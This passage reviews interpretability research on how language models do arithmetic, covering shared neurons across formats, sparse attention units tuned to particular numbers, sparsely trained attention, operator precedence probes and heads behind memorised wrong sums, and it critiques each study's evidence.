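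Naganna and colleagues found that some of these neurons are important in all three formats. When a model solved a problem in one format but not in another, they copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run to the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the wrong answers for addition and subtraction. They conclude that the failures come from how the shared neurons are activated, not from separate circuits for each format. But activations this late in the model may already contain the answer, so the repair doesn't show what went wrong earlier. For example, the attention heads might have copied the wrong numbers.

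### Attention units for particular numbers

Researchers find the same kind of patchwork when they split attention into smaller parts. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained replacements for the attention layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Each replacement has about 32,000 small units in place of the original layer's 32 heads. Each unit can write in only one direction in the residual stream, and only 128 units are active at each token.

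For "36 + 62 =", three units bring information about the first number to the last token. One is active when that number is between 27 and 43, another when it ends in 4, 5 or 6, and the third when it ends in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. Three more units identify the second number. One is active for numbers ending in 2, another for 55 to 99, and the third for 38 to 63, so only 62 activates all three.

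The conditions change with the operation:

| Unit in layer 15 | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3646 | Second number ends in 2 | Smaller number ends in 2 | Second number is 2 or 12 | Second number is 2 |
| 3648 | Second number ends in 4 | Smaller number ends in 4 | Second number is 4, 24 or 40 | Second number is 4 |
| 2668 | Unrelated | Unrelated | Second number is 3, 6, 30 or 60 | Second number is around 3 or 30 |

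The subtraction column is hard to explain by position alone, because the smaller number can come first or second. But by layer 15 the vector at the second number may contain information about the first, so a unit that always reads from the second position could still respond to whichever number is smaller.

Some of these units are also active in ordinary text. Unit 3648 responds to a football team's "4-4-2 formation", which involves no calculation. Another unit, which responds to numbers around 62 and their multiples in multiplication and division, is active in a sentence about a boxer who landed 202 of 622 punches. The sentence then gives the percentage, so it involves division, though not in the layout of the test prompts. These texts are among those that activate the units most strongly, so they don't show how often the units respond to unrelated numbers.

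A unit's activity depends on the values it copies as well as on its attention weights, so these conditions can't be read directly as rules for where the unit attends. Suppose a unit always gives the first number 90% of its attention, but the value it copies is 1 for numbers from 27 to 43 and 0 for all others. The unit will respond to 36 and not to 50, even though its attention is the same in both cases.

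This could easily be happening here, because units share query and key weights in groups of 128. All the units in a group have the same attention pattern and differ only in what they copy. He and colleagues acknowledge that this sharing makes the units harder to understand separately. Units could therefore respond only to certain numbers even if heads always look at one place, as Nikankin and colleagues described. To tell the two kinds of selectivity apart, one would have to plot the attention weights and the values separately as the number changes.

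### An addition model with few connections

Another approach is to train a model to use as little attention as possible. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) put a gate on every query-key pair that either lets information through or blocks it, and penalised open gates during training. After GPT-2 was trained further with this method, it kept only 0.22% of its connections, while its prediction error rose from 3.48 to about 3.50.

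A small model that adds two-digit numbers illustrates the idea. It has four layers with one head each and was trained with the penalty from the start. In the first layer, each digit of the answer attends to the digits in the matching column. In the second, the model attends to the carry only when the sum needs one. An ordinary model trained on the same task also gives the correct sums in the published examples, but it spreads its attention over many tokens, so a correct answer is little evidence of where a model attends.

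In the first layer, the head attends to digits in the matching column but not the other column, so "digits attend to digits" would be too broad a rule. Because the numbers always have two digits, attending to fixed positions would produce the same pattern. Testing numbers of different lengths would show whether the head still attends to matching columns when their positions change.

The digits of 27 + 15 and 27 + 12 are in the same positions, but only the first sum needs a carry. A rule based only on position, or only on whether a token is a digit, would predict the same attention for both sums. The second layer must be using information about the digits' values, which the first layer could have supplied. The published maps show only a few sums, including one with a single carry and one with two. It would be easy to check all 8,100 ordered pairs of numbers from 10 to 99.

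A clean pattern in a model trained this way may not exist in an ordinary one. Draye and colleagues compared GPT-2 before and after the extra training on two language tasks. Only about 40–50% of the most important heads were the same. Individual connections overlapped by 5–10%, compared with 2–5% for randomly matched heads. The researchers want the model to reorganise its calculation into something simpler, so they don't see this as a failure, but it makes the sparse model poor evidence for what a particular head in the original was doing.

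### The order of operations

To solve "2 + 3 × 3", a model has to find all the numbers and multiply before it adds, or it will get 15 instead of 11. *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues, 2025) tests Llama 3.2-3B on expressions with three single-digit numbers and two operators, with and without brackets. The model answered 4,401 of 8,547 correctly, and the paper analyses only those.

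When the model's internal vectors were converted into predictions, the intermediate result (9 in this example) was the top prediction at some layer in 63.6% of cases. It always reached the top after a feed-forward layer, not after attention. However, removing the first layer's attention output made 95.7% of the answers wrong, and removing the second layer's made 42.2% wrong. The model therefore relies on something from early attention, but this test doesn't show which tokens the heads attend to, because it removes every head in a layer at once.

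Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the vectors at the operators, taken just after the first layer's attention. It predicted with 100% accuracy whether the model should carry out an operation first or second. They take this as strong evidence that the model represents the order of operations, but position could again explain the result. In their examples "(2 + 3) × 4" and "(2 × 3) + 4", the operator that comes first in the text is also the one to carry out first, so a classifier could succeed by detecting whether an operator comes first or second.

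The classifier also couldn't succeed on every expression by using the order of operations alone. When a left-to-right model reaches the multiplication sign in "2 × 3 + 4" or "2 × (3 + 4)", it has seen only "2 ×", but the multiplication comes first in one expression and second in the other. Unless the tokenizer joins the sign to the bracket, the model's vectors at the sign are identical and no classifier can separate them. The perfect score therefore suggests that the test contained few such pairs, or that the tokenizer joined the sign to the bracket.

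In another experiment, the researchers swapped parts of the vectors for "+" and the multiplication sign. In some expressions, this changed the model's prediction to the answer for the wrong order of operations. They chose the parts that most increased the score of this wrong answer, so the experiment shows that a small edit can change the order the model follows, but not that the model normally stores the order in those parts.

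### Memorised answers through the same heads

Where a head attends, what the model computes from that information, and whether the answer is right are separate questions. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) describes a late head whose output, when converted into a prediction, ranks the correct answer first in 22% of cases, although the head hardly attends to the numbers. Most of its attention goes to the marker at the start of the text, and much of the rest goes to tokens such as "=". Removing the head leaves accuracy at 100%. Earlier parts of the model have probably already computed the answer.

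Attention heads can also attend to the right digits while the model gives a wrong answer. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a four-layer transformer on 40,000 sums of four-digit numbers, 5% of which had random wrong answers. At first, the model gave correct answers even to the mislabelled sums. It later memorised the wrong answers, while still solving new sums almost perfectly.

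The model still calculated the correct answers to mislabelled sums after it had memorised the wrong ones. Du and colleagues converted its vectors into predictions for the first digit of the answer. On these sums, the third layer predicted the correct digit about half the time and the memorised digit about 10% of the time. The final layer no longer predicted the correct digit and almost always predicted the memorised one.

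Memorised answers and answers to new sums depend on the same four first-layer heads. Two attend to the thousands digits of the two numbers, and two to the hundreds digits. Du and colleagues disabled each pair by making tokens attend only to themselves. Disabling the thousands heads sharply reduced performance on new sums and harmed recall of memorised answers less. Disabling the hundreds heads harmed recall about as much but affected new sums only slightly. They conclude that the model spreads each memorised answer over several digits and intermediate results instead of looking it up with a single key.

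These heads are in the first layer, so where they attend can't depend on whether the model has memorised an answer to the sum. They attend to the digits of 3536 + 4028 in the same pattern as for any other sum, yet the model gives the memorised answer, 6108, instead of 7564. No one could tell from the attention map alone that the model would recall an answer.

The difference appears in the feed-forward layers. One neuron's activation on this sum fell from 2.07 before the model memorised the wrong answer to 0.18 afterwards, although its response to most other sums changed little. When Du and colleagues restored the earlier activations in the higher feed-forward layers, the model lost much of its ability to recall the wrong answers but could still solve new sums.
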